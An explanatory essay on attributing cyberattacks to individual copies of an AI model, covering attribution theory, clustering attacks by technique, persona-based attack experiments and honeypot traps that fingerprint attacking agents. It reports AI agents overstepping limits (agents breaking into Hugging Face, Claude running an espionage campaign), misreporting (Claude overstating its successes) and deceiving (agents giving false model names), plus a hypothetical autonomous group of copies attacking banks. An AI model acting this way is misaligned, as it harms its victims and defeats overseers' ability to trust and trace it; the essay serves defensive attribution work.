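# Attributing an attack to one copy of an AI model among many

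## What is being attributed, and to which unit

*Cyber Threats to Elections*, a glossary from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines cyber attribution as "a determination of the perpetrators and/or sponsors of a cyber operation". Until recently, the perpetrator was in practice a person or a group of people, however many machines the attack passed through. AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools, complicate this because a single model can run as thousands of copies at once. If one copy breaks into a bank, the bank's investigators might work out which model did it but not which copy. Most of the methods they would try come from decades of work against human hackers.

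### Machines, people and sponsors

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin explains that "Who did it?" can have three answers: a machine, the person at the keyboard, or the party that bears ultimate responsibility. In his invented example, someone takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. The intruder got into Karen's computer from another one in Greece, where George is typing. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in the FSB, Russia's security service, who complained about the San Francisco facility.

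Investigators start with the internet address that connected to the San Francisco computer. A subpoena to the internet provider that owns the address may get them the subscriber's name, if the provider still has its logs and did not share the address among many customers. That leads them to Karen, whose computer is a hop point, an intermediary system that disguises an attacker's real location. Malware on her computer keeps contacting an address in Greece, so they investigate that address next, and continue until they reach the origin or can trace the attack no further.

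Forensic work on the machines cannot show who was typing, because someone may have stolen George's password. So investigators also consider which hackers have used that Greek address before, who mostly uses this malware, and a question about the facility's security that George posted in a private forum eight days before the attack. Typing rhythm can be enough to single out an individual. But Lin adds a caveat, which matters a good deal for AI, that without a database tying such a signature to a name, investigators can conclude only that the same individual carried out two intrusions.

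Deciding who is ultimately responsible is harder still. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case for Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and that without an agreed rule the choice depends on political judgement as well as facts.

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide the analysis into three levels. Technical work establishes how the intrusion happened, operational work builds a picture of the attack's architecture and the attacker's profile, and strategic work asks who was responsible and why. They expect uncertainty to grow from the technical level to the strategic, since log files and code can show how an intruder got in but rarely reveal a motive. The final goal, in their view, is to name an organisation or government, and individuals matter mainly as a route to it. In one of their examples, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike started with the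 online handle "cpyy", connected it through registration data to a man named Chen Ping, and then used photographs from an online album to place him at the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit.

That method works because a person has a name, an employer and personal photos that last for years, but a copy of an AI model may have none of these.

### Why analysts give a confidence level, and what the answer is for

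Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree rather than as solved or unsolved. Its quality depends on the skills and time available and on how careful the attacker was. Some common clues, such as working hours and language settings, are easy to fake, but investigators still use them to corroborate what they already suspect. Analysts therefore state a degree of confidence. The security firm Sophos adapted its confidence scale from one that ODNI publishes. In Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, high confidence generally means sound reasoning, consistent good reporting from several sources and few gaps in the intelligence.

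In 2013 the security firm Mandiant published a report on a long espionage campaign by a group it called APT1. According to Lin, Mandiant had high confidence that the group belonged with Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, but much less confidence in the real names of the individual hackers, so certainty does not always fall as one moves from the person to the organisation. Mandiant also acknowledged that some other well-resourced, Chinese-speaking organisation might have run a similar campaign right outside the unit's gates. By contrast, the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung found that states gave a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few of their official attributions.

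The level of attribution someone needs, and how certain it must be, depend on what they want to do with the answer. A victim who wants to stop an attack in progress needs to know which machine it is coming from. Eichensehr (2020) points out in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* that a US prosecutor who wants to charge economic espionage needs evidence of a foreign government's involvement. She also describes how insurers responded to NotPetya, a cyberattack that the United States and its allies attributed to the Russian military. Insurers invoked their cyberwar exclusions and refused claims from companies with hundreds of millions of dollars of damage, so coverage depended on who the attacker was. In the most serious cases, states may take an attacker's infrastructure offline or even use force in self-defence.

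Jon Bateman writes in a Carnegie Endowment collection that US officials most often cite deterrence as their reason for naming attackers in public, though most American experts doubt that naming alone deters much. Sometimes the aim is more practical. US law requires the government to name the targets of its sanctions and prosecutions, so it has to attribute an attack before it can sanction or prosecute anyone. Fines, sanctions and prison all presuppose that attribution leads to somebody with something to lose.

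### What changes when the intruder is a model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A copy is any duplicate of the weights, running or stored. Two copies with the same weights are the same model, much as two files with the same contents are the same document. If somebody trains a copy further, its weights change and it becomes a fine-tuned variant, but it still counts as a copy of the original model.

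A model's weights do nothing until a computer runs them. An instance, or run, is one execution of the model, with its own context, memory and credentials (the passwords and keys that let it into other systems). The context is the text, instructions and stored memory that the instance works from. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and returns the results. The operator, if there is one, is the person or organisation that deploys the agent. The vendor is the company that hosts the model and logs calls to it.

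Two instances with identical weights can behave very differently because their contexts differ. For example, one might have instructions to check a bank's software for flaws while the other has a plan to rob the bank. The harness also affects behavior. If every intrusion begins with the same scan, the scan may come from a script in the harness rather than from the model.

So where Lin had one person at a keyboard, an investigator now has several things to choose from:

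- The weights. "This model did it" narrows the search to the model's copies and goes no further. It might justify a warning to the developer.
- A fine-tuned variant. This narrows the search to copies with the same further training. If one group made the variant and never shared it, naming the variant comes close to naming the group.
- One instance. This is the most exact answer: a particular run, with particular credentials, sent the commands. It may also be nearly useless, since an instance can finish in minutes and leave nothing to stop or punish.
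- A line of instances that share memory. An instance writes notes before it ends, and the next one reads them and carries on with the plan. A line can last for months.
- The operator. If a person or company deployed the agent, investigators are back on familiar legal ground.

A line of instances is probably the nearest thing to what people mean by "the same attacker". Unlike a human hacker, though, it branches when two instances start from the same notes, and it can move to different weights if the notes pass to a fine-tuned variant or another model. Theories of AI individuality disagree about which of these units is the real agent, but an investigator can often leave that open and choose the unit that suits the purpose, as with machines and people. A developer who wants to fix a dangerous tendency needs to identify the weights, while someone who wants to prevent next week's attack needs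 to identify the line, because shutting down one instance achieves little if its successor has the notes.

### Tools, and copies that nobody directs

Often the operator is the only unit that matters. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it labelled GTG-1002 and judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests AI systems, puts the number of targets at roughly 30, including large technology companies and government agencies. The attackers built a harness around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. People set the objectives and rough constraints, and Claude did most of the rest, which included scouting the targets, exploiting weaknesses, moving through the networks and collecting data. The harness split the work into thousands of small tasks that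 each looked like ordinary security work. Claude also overstated its successes, so people had to check whether the stolen credentials worked.

Although the model did most of the labour here, which instance did what hardly matters for blame. Every instance was working for the same people, and a government or a court would want to know who those people were. They can be hard to identify. Irregular warns that more capable groups could spread their work over several vendors, so that no vendor sees more than a fragment of it.

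Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent goes beyond what its operator wanted. Lin describes a human version of this, in which the leader of a loosely run organisation expresses an intent, a subordinate goes further than the leader would accept, and it is unclear how responsibility is divided between them. With AI agents, the gap between intent and action can be even wider. In July 2026, agents operated by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was their operator whether or not anyone there wanted the break-in, so there was at least a company to question.

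In a hypothetical case, a group of AI copies runs with no human operator, on rented hardware in a country whose government tolerates it. The group is a tenant and the country is its host state. Nobody has publicly documented such a tenancy, so any view of how an investigation would go has to rely on incidents at AI companies and testing bodies, laboratory experiments, and experience with human hackers.

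Some of the old methods would still work. The tenant's traffic comes from machines with addresses, and whoever rents out the hardware may have payment records. But if the tenant runs the weights itself, no vendor has logs of its calls, and there is no person to identify or arrest. The machines are also in a foreign country. According to Lin, investigators in that position ask the local authorities for help, and may hack into the machine themselves if the authorities refuse. A government that has chosen to tolerate the tenant may well refuse.

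A chapter on international law in the Carnegie Endowment collection suggests that it would be difficult to attribute an attack to the host state rather than to the copies. Courts have used two main tests for when a state is responsible for a group outside its government: a strict one, which asks whether the state had effective control of the group, and a looser one, which asks whether it had overall control. Both require evidence of control, so tolerating the group is not enough. The alternative is due diligence, under which a state breaches its own duty if it knows, or should know, about a seriously harmful operation from its territory and fails to take the feasible steps against it. The state is then responsible for its failure to act, which is a lesser wrong than the attack and justifies a milder response. Lawyers developed these rules for groups of people, and it is unclear how far they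 would apply to a group of AI copies.

Blaming the tenant as a whole is a more serious option. States generally answer for their armed forces, so the victim of a warship's missile does not first need to know which sailor launched it. In Lin's example, the government must prove that a rogue captain acted alone. Whether a tenant resembles a navy in this respect depends on what its copies share. Naming the tenant may be good enough for most purposes if they share plans, memory and money, but not if they share only a hosting provider.

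### A worked example: 1,000 copies and one bank

Suppose that 1,000 copies of one model are running. A tenant runs 200 of them in a host state, and companies, laboratories and private individuals run the other 800 elsewhere. An attack hits a bank in a foreign country, and the bank's investigators establish that the attacker was a copy of this model.

If they know nothing else and treat every copy as equally likely, the chance that the attack came from the tenant is 200 in 1,000, or 20%, and the chance for any particular copy is 0.1%. (Equal odds are a crude starting point, because a copy with hacking tools and open internet access is more likely to be the source than one that answers customers' emails.) Further proof that the weights match does not change these figures, because all 1,000 copies have the same weights unless someone has fine-tuned them. Proof that the attack came from the tenant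 would rule out the other 800 copies but still leave 200 candidates, each with a 0.5% chance.

Many of the 800 copies elsewhere have operators, and one of those operators may have ordered the attack. In that case, the bank is dealing with an ordinary crime committed with an unusual tool. To narrow the attribution from the model to one copy, the investigators need evidence that differs between copies, such as changed weights, a distinctive harness, credentials that only one line of instances held, or a record of what a particular run did.

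## Grouping attacks by technique, tools and infrastructure

The bank's investigators have evidence from only one intrusion, which is rarely enough to single out an attacker. If they can show that the same attacker also broke into a hospital, they can pool the evidence from both intrusions. Analysts group intrusions that they judge to be the work of one actor into a cluster, usually well before they know who the actor is.

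### How analysts build a cluster

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) sets out a widely used scheme for recording intrusions. Analysts break an attack into single steps, called events, and draw each event as a diamond with four corners: the adversary, the capability (anything from custom malware to guessing passwords by hand), the infrastructure and the victim. They give each corner a confidence level and note details such as the time and the phase of the attack.

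At first they usually have to leave the adversary corner empty. They try to fill it by pivoting, which means using a corner they know to find one they don't. For example, malware on the bank's server might contact an internet address, the address might turn up in the hospital's logs, and the hospital might have caught a second piece of malware that the bank missed. They have to be careful with the infrastructure corner, because the machine there may be only a hop point, like Karen's computer.

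To group attacks, analysts decide what question they want to answer, then choose and weight the features relevant to it. In one example, Caltagirone and colleagues look for attacks by the same adversary, so they require the same three-step process, the same internet address and an identical malware file. Applying this rule to 17 events and sequences of events gives three groups, with three items left over. They warn that analysts can add an unrelated event to a group because it involves the same public tool or shared hosting. Analysts then match new events against the contaminated group, so the first mistake leads to more.

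Analysts need shared names for attackers' behaviour to compare it across victims. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of this behaviour, sorts it into tactics, which are the attacker's immediate goals (such as moving to another machine), and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. Procedures are the exact tools, commands and settings used to carry out a technique. Analysts call all three TTPs and treat them as an attacker's habits. The catalogue also has a page of techniques for each known hacking group. MITRE describes these groups as clusters of activity and notes that organisations' definitions of a group may conflict.

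Mandiant keeps new clusters separate until its analysts can justify merging them, and labels each one UNC, for uncategorised, plus a number. *Going ATOMIC* (Berninger, 2019) reports that the firm had thousands of these clusters and 50 named groups at the time. Analysts merge a cluster into a named group once they can prove the link. They give a cluster its own name only when they understand how the attackers operate in each phase of an attack and have tied them to a state programme or a criminal operation.

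Linking a cluster of attacks to a known group can take a long time. Mandiant published details of the attackers behind the 2020 SolarWinds compromise under the label UNC2452, and merged that cluster into the Russian group APT29 many months later (Collier and Ronis, 2023, *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution*). Collier and Ronis also warn that the name "Winnti" lost much of its meaning because different organisations clustered attacks under it inconsistently.

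Google now owns Mandiant, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) replaced many of the older group names but kept the UNC label for early investigations. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* grades the links between clusters as confirmed (full confidence), suspected (high or moderate confidence) or possible (low confidence). Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, normally wants at least two related events before it creates a cluster, and six months of observation before it treats the cluster as a single actor.

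### Strong and weak links

A link between two intrusions is stronger when fewer other attackers could have left the same trace. Intrusions that share a private key, a server under one attacker's exclusive control, or a paid hosting account probably have a common source, while intrusions that use the same free scanning tool may be unrelated. Unit 42 counts common tools, public exploits and generic infrastructure as weak evidence, and unusual configurations and custom modules as strong evidence. Internet addresses change hands, so a match a year apart is weaker evidence than a match on the same day.

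Berninger describes how Mandiant turned this into a score. For each trait of a cluster, such as a malware family, the software multiplies how often the trait appears in that cluster by the logarithm of its rarity across all clusters. If 2 clusters in 1,000 use a piece of malware, the rarity factor is ln(500), or about 6.2. If 900 in 1,000 use targeted phishing emails, the factor is about 0.1, so phishing adds little to the score. The software then compares two clusters' scores within each topic (malware, infrastructure and so on) and combines the results into a single figure.

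Mandiant's analysts felt that malware should count more than server locations when grouping attacks, but they could not agree on objective weights. So they split well-documented groups into thousands of artificial fragments. Because they knew which fragments belonged together, they could fit the weights that best reunited them.

Techniques are fairly weak evidence for linking an attack to a group, even among human hackers. In *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) examined the 152 groups in a 2024 version of ATT&CK and found that only 34% had a technique that no other group used. Software was more distinctive, as 73% of groups had software that no other group used, but this figure fell to 24% in Malpedia, a larger database with sparser records on most groups.

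Saha and colleagues also measured the overlap between every pair of groups by dividing the number of techniques that both groups use by the number that either uses. The overlap is 0 if the groups share no techniques and 1 if their lists are identical. The average was 0.07 and the highest was 0.55. Some of the higher scores mean little because the shared techniques are common. For example, TA459 and APT12 have five recorded techniques each and an overlap of 0.43, but they share only three techniques, each of which many groups use, such as emailing a malicious attachment.

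### One model playing five hacking groups

If an attacker's habits come from an AI model, unrelated attackers who use that model could develop the same habits. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Synthetic APTs* (2026). (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a well-resourced and usually state-backed hacking group.) They had the model play Russia's APT28, APT29 and APT44, China's APT41, and North Korea's Lazarus Group. They wrote a long prompt for each persona from the group's ATT&CK page, covering its history, style of operation and signature techniques. The harness and base instructions stayed the same throughout, and each practice network had the same entry point and objectives for every persona.

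The experiments used two of these networks, called cyber ranges. The enterprise range imitated a technology company with about 20 machines. The military range had about 15 machines, which belonged to a healthcare provider and a government agency behind separate firewalls. An AI defender, either Opus 4.6 or the smaller alias2-mini, had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attacker arrived, and the two then competed for about five and a half hours. Each of the five personas was tested on both ranges against both defenders, for a total of 20 experiments.

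The persona did not affect who won. All ten attacks on the enterprise range succeeded and took over between 2 and 12 machines. On the military range, nine of the ten attackers took over no machines, and the tenth took over two after the defender's session had ended.

The persona made little difference to how the attacks began. Balassone and colleagues report that in all 20 experiments the agent scanned for targets, looked for running services and tried to guess passwords. On the military range, some attacks went no further. With Opus 4.6 defending, the APT28 and APT44 personas used the same three techniques, an overlap of 1. The APT29 persona used those three and a phishing email, for an overlap of 0.75 with each of the others. Balassone and colleagues give no overall figure for the overlap between personas.

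The most striking convergence came on the enterprise range. In 8 of the 10 experiments there, the attacker took over Velociraptor, a tool that defenders use to monitor and manage their machines, and sent its own commands through it. No group's profile included this trick. (One summary paragraph in the paper gives the count as all ten.)

Balassone and colleagues did find differences between the personas in the later stages of successful attacks. They associate the APT28 persona with pass-the-hash (logging in with a stolen password hash without cracking it) and the APT29 persona with DCSync (tricking a network's central server into sending password data). Their own lists of techniques weaken these associations somewhat, because pass-the-hash appears under at least four of the five personas and DCSync also appears under APT44.

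They then compared each persona's actions on the enterprise range with the documented profile of the real group. Precision is the share of the agent's techniques that appear in that profile.

| Persona | Techniques observed | Of these, in the group's profile | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

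They conclude from this that anyone with a capable model could plausibly pass for one of these groups, and that attribution by TTPs is collapsing.

The precision figures are weaker support for that than they appear. Many techniques appear in several groups' profiles, so an agent with no persona might also score well. Ruling this out would require runs without a persona and scores for the APT28 runs against the other four profiles, and Balassone and colleagues report neither. They also wrote the prompts from the same pages they used for scoring, and they did not ask analysts to name the attacker from the logs. Analysts might not have been fooled, because none of the personas used custom malware, encrypted command channels or methods of destroying evidence. Custom malware is one of the most heavily weighted traits in Mandiant's score.

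The convergence is harder to dismiss, but its cause is uncertain. Login details for Velociraptor were already set up on the range, and a human intruder who found them might well have used them too. The shared opening moves could come from the harness, whose base instructions ranked types of attack, or from the fact that every agent started with no knowledge of the network. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one attacking model and used one harness for all the main experiments. In a preliminary check with a second harness, they reproduced distinctive signatures for two of the five groups, which if anything counts against complete convergence. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company that builds the attacking framework, so they have some commercial interest in showing that the framework can imitate state hackers.

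The experiment also differs from the case of a tenant because the prompts told the model whom to imitate. Copies without such prompts might act even more alike, or less alike if their memories and goals have drifted apart.

### False merging and false splitting

Analysts can make two opposite errors when grouping attacks by copies of a model. In a false merge, they put attacks by different copies into one cluster because the copies act alike. In a false split, they divide one copy's attacks among several clusters because it improvises new tools each time. *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder*, by David Kasabji, who leads threat intelligence at Conscia, describes both errors. Two unrelated attackers could use the same agent against similar networks and leave very similar traces. One attacker could also look different from victim to victim because the agent picks a new path each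 time.

Kasabji gives no data for this argument, but there is some evidence for both halves of it. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) gave four older models 100 attempts each at the same vulnerable server, with the same prompt and harness. GPT-4o-mini used 98 distinct strategies, qwen2.5-coder used 69 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used 48. Claude Sonnet 4 used 28, but it ran at a different randomness setting by mistake, and overloaded servers cut 39 of its runs short. Yet GPT-4o-mini attacked the file-transfer service first in 82% of its runs. An analyst comparing whole strategies might therefore have counted GPT-4o-mini as 98 attackers, while comparing only first moves would have put most of its runs in a single cluster.

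The models also failed in characteristic ways. For example, qwen2.5-coder declared itself finished too early in 52 runs. Traits like this may help to identify the model, but not to tell its copies apart. Some may not come from the model itself. In about half of their runs, qwen2.5-coder and GPT-4o-mini tried a password from one service on another, while the other two models never did. But the harness kept qwen2.5-coder's whole session in memory and trimmed the memory of the others, and GPT-4o-mini tended to run for more steps. Erdem therefore cannot say how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

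The usual way to avoid grouping different attackers together makes it more likely that one attacker will be mistaken for several. Unit 42 compares exact tools, commands and settings as well as general techniques, and it treats a sudden change in them as a possible sign of a different actor. That makes sense for people, who keep their habits. But if an AI agent writes a new tool for every victim, each new tool will look like such a change even when the attacker is the same.

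Rarity may also become less reliable as evidence of a shared author. A scoring method like Mandiant's gives a very high weight to a script that nobody has seen before, because such a script normally has one author. But if 200 copies of one model meet the same problem, they might each write much the same script, and the matches would count as strong evidence that one attacker wrote them all.

The two errors also cause different problems. A false merge might lead the bank to blame the tenant for an attack by a copy that some company runs elsewhere. A false split makes a months-long campaign look like unrelated incidents, so nobody looks for the line of instances behind it.

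### An overlap of 0.6

Suppose that the bank and the hospital compare notes. Each attacker used 16 techniques, and 12 of these appear in both intrusions. That makes 20 different techniques in total, so the overlap is 12/20, or 0.6. No pair of groups in Saha and colleagues' data scores that high, and an analyst who went by those figures would be tempted to merge the two intrusions at once. (The comparison is a rough one, because a group's profile pools many attacks over several years.)

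But investigators know that both attackers were copies of the same model. Suppose testers have run this model many times on similar networks, with separate memories and goals, and found that unrelated attacks overlap by 0.55 on average. For two attacks with 16 techniques each, that corresponds to about 11.4 shared techniques. The attacks on the bank and the hospital share 12, which is less than one technique above that figure.

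How strong this excess is as evidence depends on how much the scores vary and how much two attacks by the same line of instances overlap. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if one suspect carried out the attack than if another did. If 20% of unrelated pairs and 30% of pairs from the same line score about 0.6, the ratio for that score is 30/20, or 1.5.

Suppose the investigators have traced the hospital attack to one of the tenant's 200 copies, and they start by giving that copy a 0.5% chance of having attacked the bank. The overlap raises the chance to about 0.75%. A reused private key could raise it from 0.5% to about 83%, if the key is 1,000 times more likely to turn up at the bank when the same copy carried out both attacks than when different copies did.

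All the figures for the model in this example are invented. Real investigators would have to measure them, and *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI hacking tools, describes one possible method. The developers of a tool called PTFusion ran it several times against the same target, aligned its reasoning steps from each run and calculated how much the sequences differed. Investigators seldom have the attacker's reasoning, but they could do the same with the commands in a victim's logs.

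The test runs would have to use a similar network and harness, because a network with one obvious way in will make all attackers look alike. Mandiant's method of using artificial fragments might also help. Testers could split up the logs of lines they know to be separate, and learn which features they can use to regroup the fragments correctly.

### Traces that still separate copies

Copies of a model can share techniques because techniques come largely from the weights and the harness. Credentials, servers, accounts, targets and timing depend more on what a particular line of instances has done and acquired, so they are more likely to differ between copies.

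Credentials are probably the best evidence for grouping attacks. A key that one copy generated, or a password that it stole, can connect two attacks that share no technique. This works only if other copies could not read the key or password, so it fails if a tenant's copies share a password store.

A server is good evidence if only one line controls it. But if all 200 of the tenant's copies send their traffic through the same few addresses, a matching address identifies only the tenant. Copies could also divide up an attack, as groups of attackers sometimes do. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, describes attacks in which one group breaks in and another takes over. It warns that pivoting from corner to corner of the diamond can then mislead analysts who do not know how the groups are related.

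Investigators can sometimes learn more about an attacker from the files on a server than from its address. In 2026 Cisco Talos collected logs and settings that AI coding tools had left on criminals' machines. In one case the researchers recovered a standing instruction file with working notes in French and a permission file with 121 pre-approved command patterns, but no conversations. They judged with medium confidence that the operator was a French speaker. In a tenant there may be no human operator, but a file of standing instructions could still point to a particular line of instances.

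The same account might pay for servers and computing power while a line goes through hundreds of instances in a few months. Payment records could therefore connect attacks that look unrelated to their victims, if investigators can get the records. According to Kasabji, cloud companies, AI vendors and governments each hold parts of the evidence that a victim cannot see.

He also expects analysts to rely more on targets and timing as individual commands become less informative. A line with a plan may keep seeking the same kind of information, whatever tools it writes. Targets are weaker evidence when many copies would choose the same ones independently, for instance because a bank has left an obvious flaw exposed. Working hours reveal little about software that can run all night, but the order of events can still be useful evidence. If a password stolen from the hospital at 14:00 is used at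 the bank at 14:05, either the same line carried out both attacks or two attackers shared the password within five minutes.

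## What model fingerprints show when copies share weights

Pooling the evidence from the bank and the hospital may show how an attacker works, but investigators also need to know which model they are dealing with. The worked examples so far have assumed that they do. To find out, investigators can look for a fingerprint, a measurable pattern in behaviour or output that points to a particular model, harness or copy. In recent experiments, fingerprints identified the model behind an attack about nine times in ten. They are far less useful for identifying the copy, and may be useless when copies share both weights and harness.

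### What the victim can see

The easiest way to identify a model is to question it. LLMmap, a method from 2025, sends eight prepared questions to an application and infers from the answers which model it runs on. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues point out in *Say Shibboleth* (2026) that the victim of an attack can't do this. The victim sees only the requests that reach its machines and the commands that run there, not the agent's conversation. Attackers sometimes expose more by mistake, but a victim can't count on it. In one campaign, Unit 42 identified the model (DeepSeek) and the harness (Hermes Agent) from session logs and settings that the attacker had left exposed.

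The victim does control the system that the agent finds. Defenders have long used honeypots, decoy machines that attract attackers. Some now contain prompt injections, hidden instructions for any AI agent that reads them. When Pasquini and colleagues used a published injection to ask attacking agents for their model's name, none of the 30 attacks revealed it. All five models in the test recognised the text as an injection, and many of the agents concluded that they were in a trap.

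So the researchers built honeypot services in which an agent must reveal information about itself to get what it is looking for. They call these shibboleth traps, after the biblical story in which people's pronunciation of one word revealed where they came from. One such trap revealed the model's true name in 14 of 15 attacks by the same five models.

### Declared names and writing style

One trap imitates a server that holds passwords and keys for electricity substations. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to outside tools. The server opens a session only if the agent states which model it runs on, and releases the keys only after the agent writes a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. A second trap imitates a company's change-approval desk and uses A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. A third, reached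 through the remote-login system SSH, requires the agent to name its model but not to write any prose.

Pasquini and colleagues tested these traps with 15 models, mostly in three popular general-purpose harnesses. Each agent got one of seven tasks, such as stealing credentials or getting in without being noticed.

In 80% of runs the agents declared a name more than once, and in 32% they gave at least one false name. In one run, Grok-4.6 first claimed to be GPT-4o, gave its true name a few minutes later, and then never gave it again. It sent 123 handshakes under 69 different strings.

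But most of the false names were placeholders or belonged to retired models or vendors, and almost none belonged to another of the 15 models. The researchers could therefore ignore any name on a blacklist of common fakes and accept the first valid name that remained. This rule was right in 89% of runs, while accepting the very first name would have been right in 76%.

The prose is a separate clue. Software breaks each text into overlapping strings of two to five characters, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and averages the results into a profile. It picks the known model whose average profile is most similar. The table shows the share of runs in which each method identified the right model. The ranges cover tests with familiar tasks and harnesses, with a task absent from the training data, and with a harness absent from it.

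| Evidence | MCP trap | A2A trap | SSH trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared name alone | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Writing style alone | 36–45% | 51–54% | No prose collected |
| Both | 90–91% | 92% | No prose collected |

Guessing among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time, so writing style carries real information. Still, most of the accuracy comes from agents that give their own name, and an attacker can tell its agents to lie. Pasquini and colleagues tried this with six models by adding an instruction to give a fake name. Accuracy from declarations fell from 95% to 8%, while accuracy from writing style only fell from 81% to 77%. (The writing-style figures are higher than in the table, probably because this test used fewer models and a single task.)

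One proposed defense is to believe an agent's declared model name only if there is a writing profile for that model, and otherwise to identify the model from its prose. This raised overall accuracy against agents that lied about their model from 8% to 79%. But all three fake names in the test belonged to models outside the set of 15. An agent that claimed to be another model in the set would get past this check.

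Accuracy may also be lower at a real bank. The bank would need to have set up a trap before the attack, and the agent would have to use it. The researchers also tuned their traps on attacks by models from the same set of 15. However, a small trial on the internet has already caught real attacks, including one by a DeepSeek model in a harness the researchers had not tested.

### Identifying the harness

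The harness affects an attack in ways that have little to do with the model's choices. For example, some harnesses hide anything that looks like a password from the model, and each has its own limit on how long a command may run.

Pasquini and colleagues built a fourth trap around these differences. It leaks three credentials in different formats. Hermes Agent and another harness, OpenClaw, each hide a different two of the three, while OpenCode and Claude Code hide none. If the agent later logs in with a full credential, its harness did not hide that format. If it sends a shortened version, the way the credential was cut may identify the harness directly. The trap also holds one request open for 150 seconds to see whether and when the harness times out, and checks whether several requests arrive at once or one after another.

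Before they ran the attacks, the researchers used the harnesses' source code to work out rules for interpreting these signs. The rules correctly identified the harness in 92% of runs across four harnesses. One of the four, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the test can't fully separate that harness's effects from the model's.

### Other fingerprints

An ordinary server rarely records several paragraphs of an attacker's prose, but it may record commands. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier system, Trace, which identified the model's family from shell commands in 98% of sessions. That test covered one model from each of seven families, in a single attack scenario.

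Websites can also record how an agent browses. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) logged clicks, scrolling, typing and pauses by agents running on 14 models, and trained a classifier to identify the model behind each visit. They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of a model's visits that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model. F1 was 96% for the most easily identified model and averaged between about 73% and 79% across models, depending on the task. Pauses were the most informative feature. Adding random delays made the classifier much less accurate, but retraining it on delayed visits restored most of its accuracy.

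These fingerprints depended heavily on the harness. With six models, a classifier trained on one harness was about as accurate as guessing on another. Training it on both restored its accuracy. In Pasquini and colleagues' tests, however, identification by writing style lost at most four percentage points of accuracy on an unfamiliar harness. A model's writing style may carry over between harnesses better than its clicks do.

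The right model may also be missing from the list of candidates. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by leaving out one model at a time and checking whether the classifier could tell that its visits came from an unfamiliar model. The classifier did somewhat better than chance for most models. But for Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was on the list, the classifier did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks. If a tenant runs a model that nobody has profiled, investigators could mistake it for one they know.

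Other work identifies the type of agent. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) distinguished six web-agent frameworks with 100% accuracy by their network connections, timing and behaviour on the page. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) distinguished seven browsing agents by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Neither result would help distinguish two copies of the same agent. *AgentTrace* (2026) identifies the underlying model from how an agent handles awkward tool calls, but the investigator has to give the agent its instructions, which the bank can't do.

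### Why identical copies give identical evidence

Pasquini and colleagues say an agent's behaviour depends on the weights, the harness, whatever was in the context before the agent reached the target, and chance, since a model usually chooses its words partly at random. Their method is meant to detect the effects of the weights and the harness despite noise from the context and chance.

They also define the discriminating power of one step of a trap, which measures how well the step can separate attackers. Each combination of model and harness assigns a probability to each possible response to the step. The total variation distance between two combinations is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of responses. It is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if their responses never overlap. The step's discriminating power is the average of this distance over all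 pairs of different combinations.

But two copies with the same weights and harness count as one combination by this definition. A trap could therefore have a perfect score of 1 and still be unable to tell any two of the tenant's copies apart.

The same result follows from likelihood ratios. Let E be everything the bank recorded, and let A and B be two copies that might have attacked it. The probability of E if A was the attacker is

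P(E | A) = Σ P(context | A) × P(E | weights, harness, context)

where the sum covers every context that A might have had. Chance is already part of the last term. If B has the same weights and harness, the last term is the same for B. If investigators also have no reason to expect different contexts in A and B, the term before it is the same too. Then P(E | A) = P(E | B), the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds between A and B stay where they were.

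More evidence of this kind doesn't help. Ten independent clues that each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 combine to a ratio of about 58, which is fairly strong evidence, but ten clues with a ratio of 1 combine to a ratio of 1. Similarly, repeating an ordinary DNA test doesn't help tell identical twins apart.

In practice, two running copies will almost never have exactly the same context, but the argument only requires that investigators don't know how the contexts differ. If they had both contexts, they could run the model many times from each and see which one more often led to something like the attack. That would take records from inside the tenant, which the bank's own logs don't contain. The argument also fails if someone has fine-tuned one of the copies.

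### From 90% for the model to 0.09% for a copy

Suppose that a fingerprint gives a 90% probability that the bank's attacker was the model with 1,000 running copies, of which the tenant runs 200. With nothing to favour any copy over another, investigators have to spread the 90% evenly:

- Any one copy: 90% ÷ 1,000 = 0.09%
- The tenant's copies together: 200 × 0.09% = 18%
- The 800 copies elsewhere: 800 × 0.09% = 72%
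- Some other model: 10%

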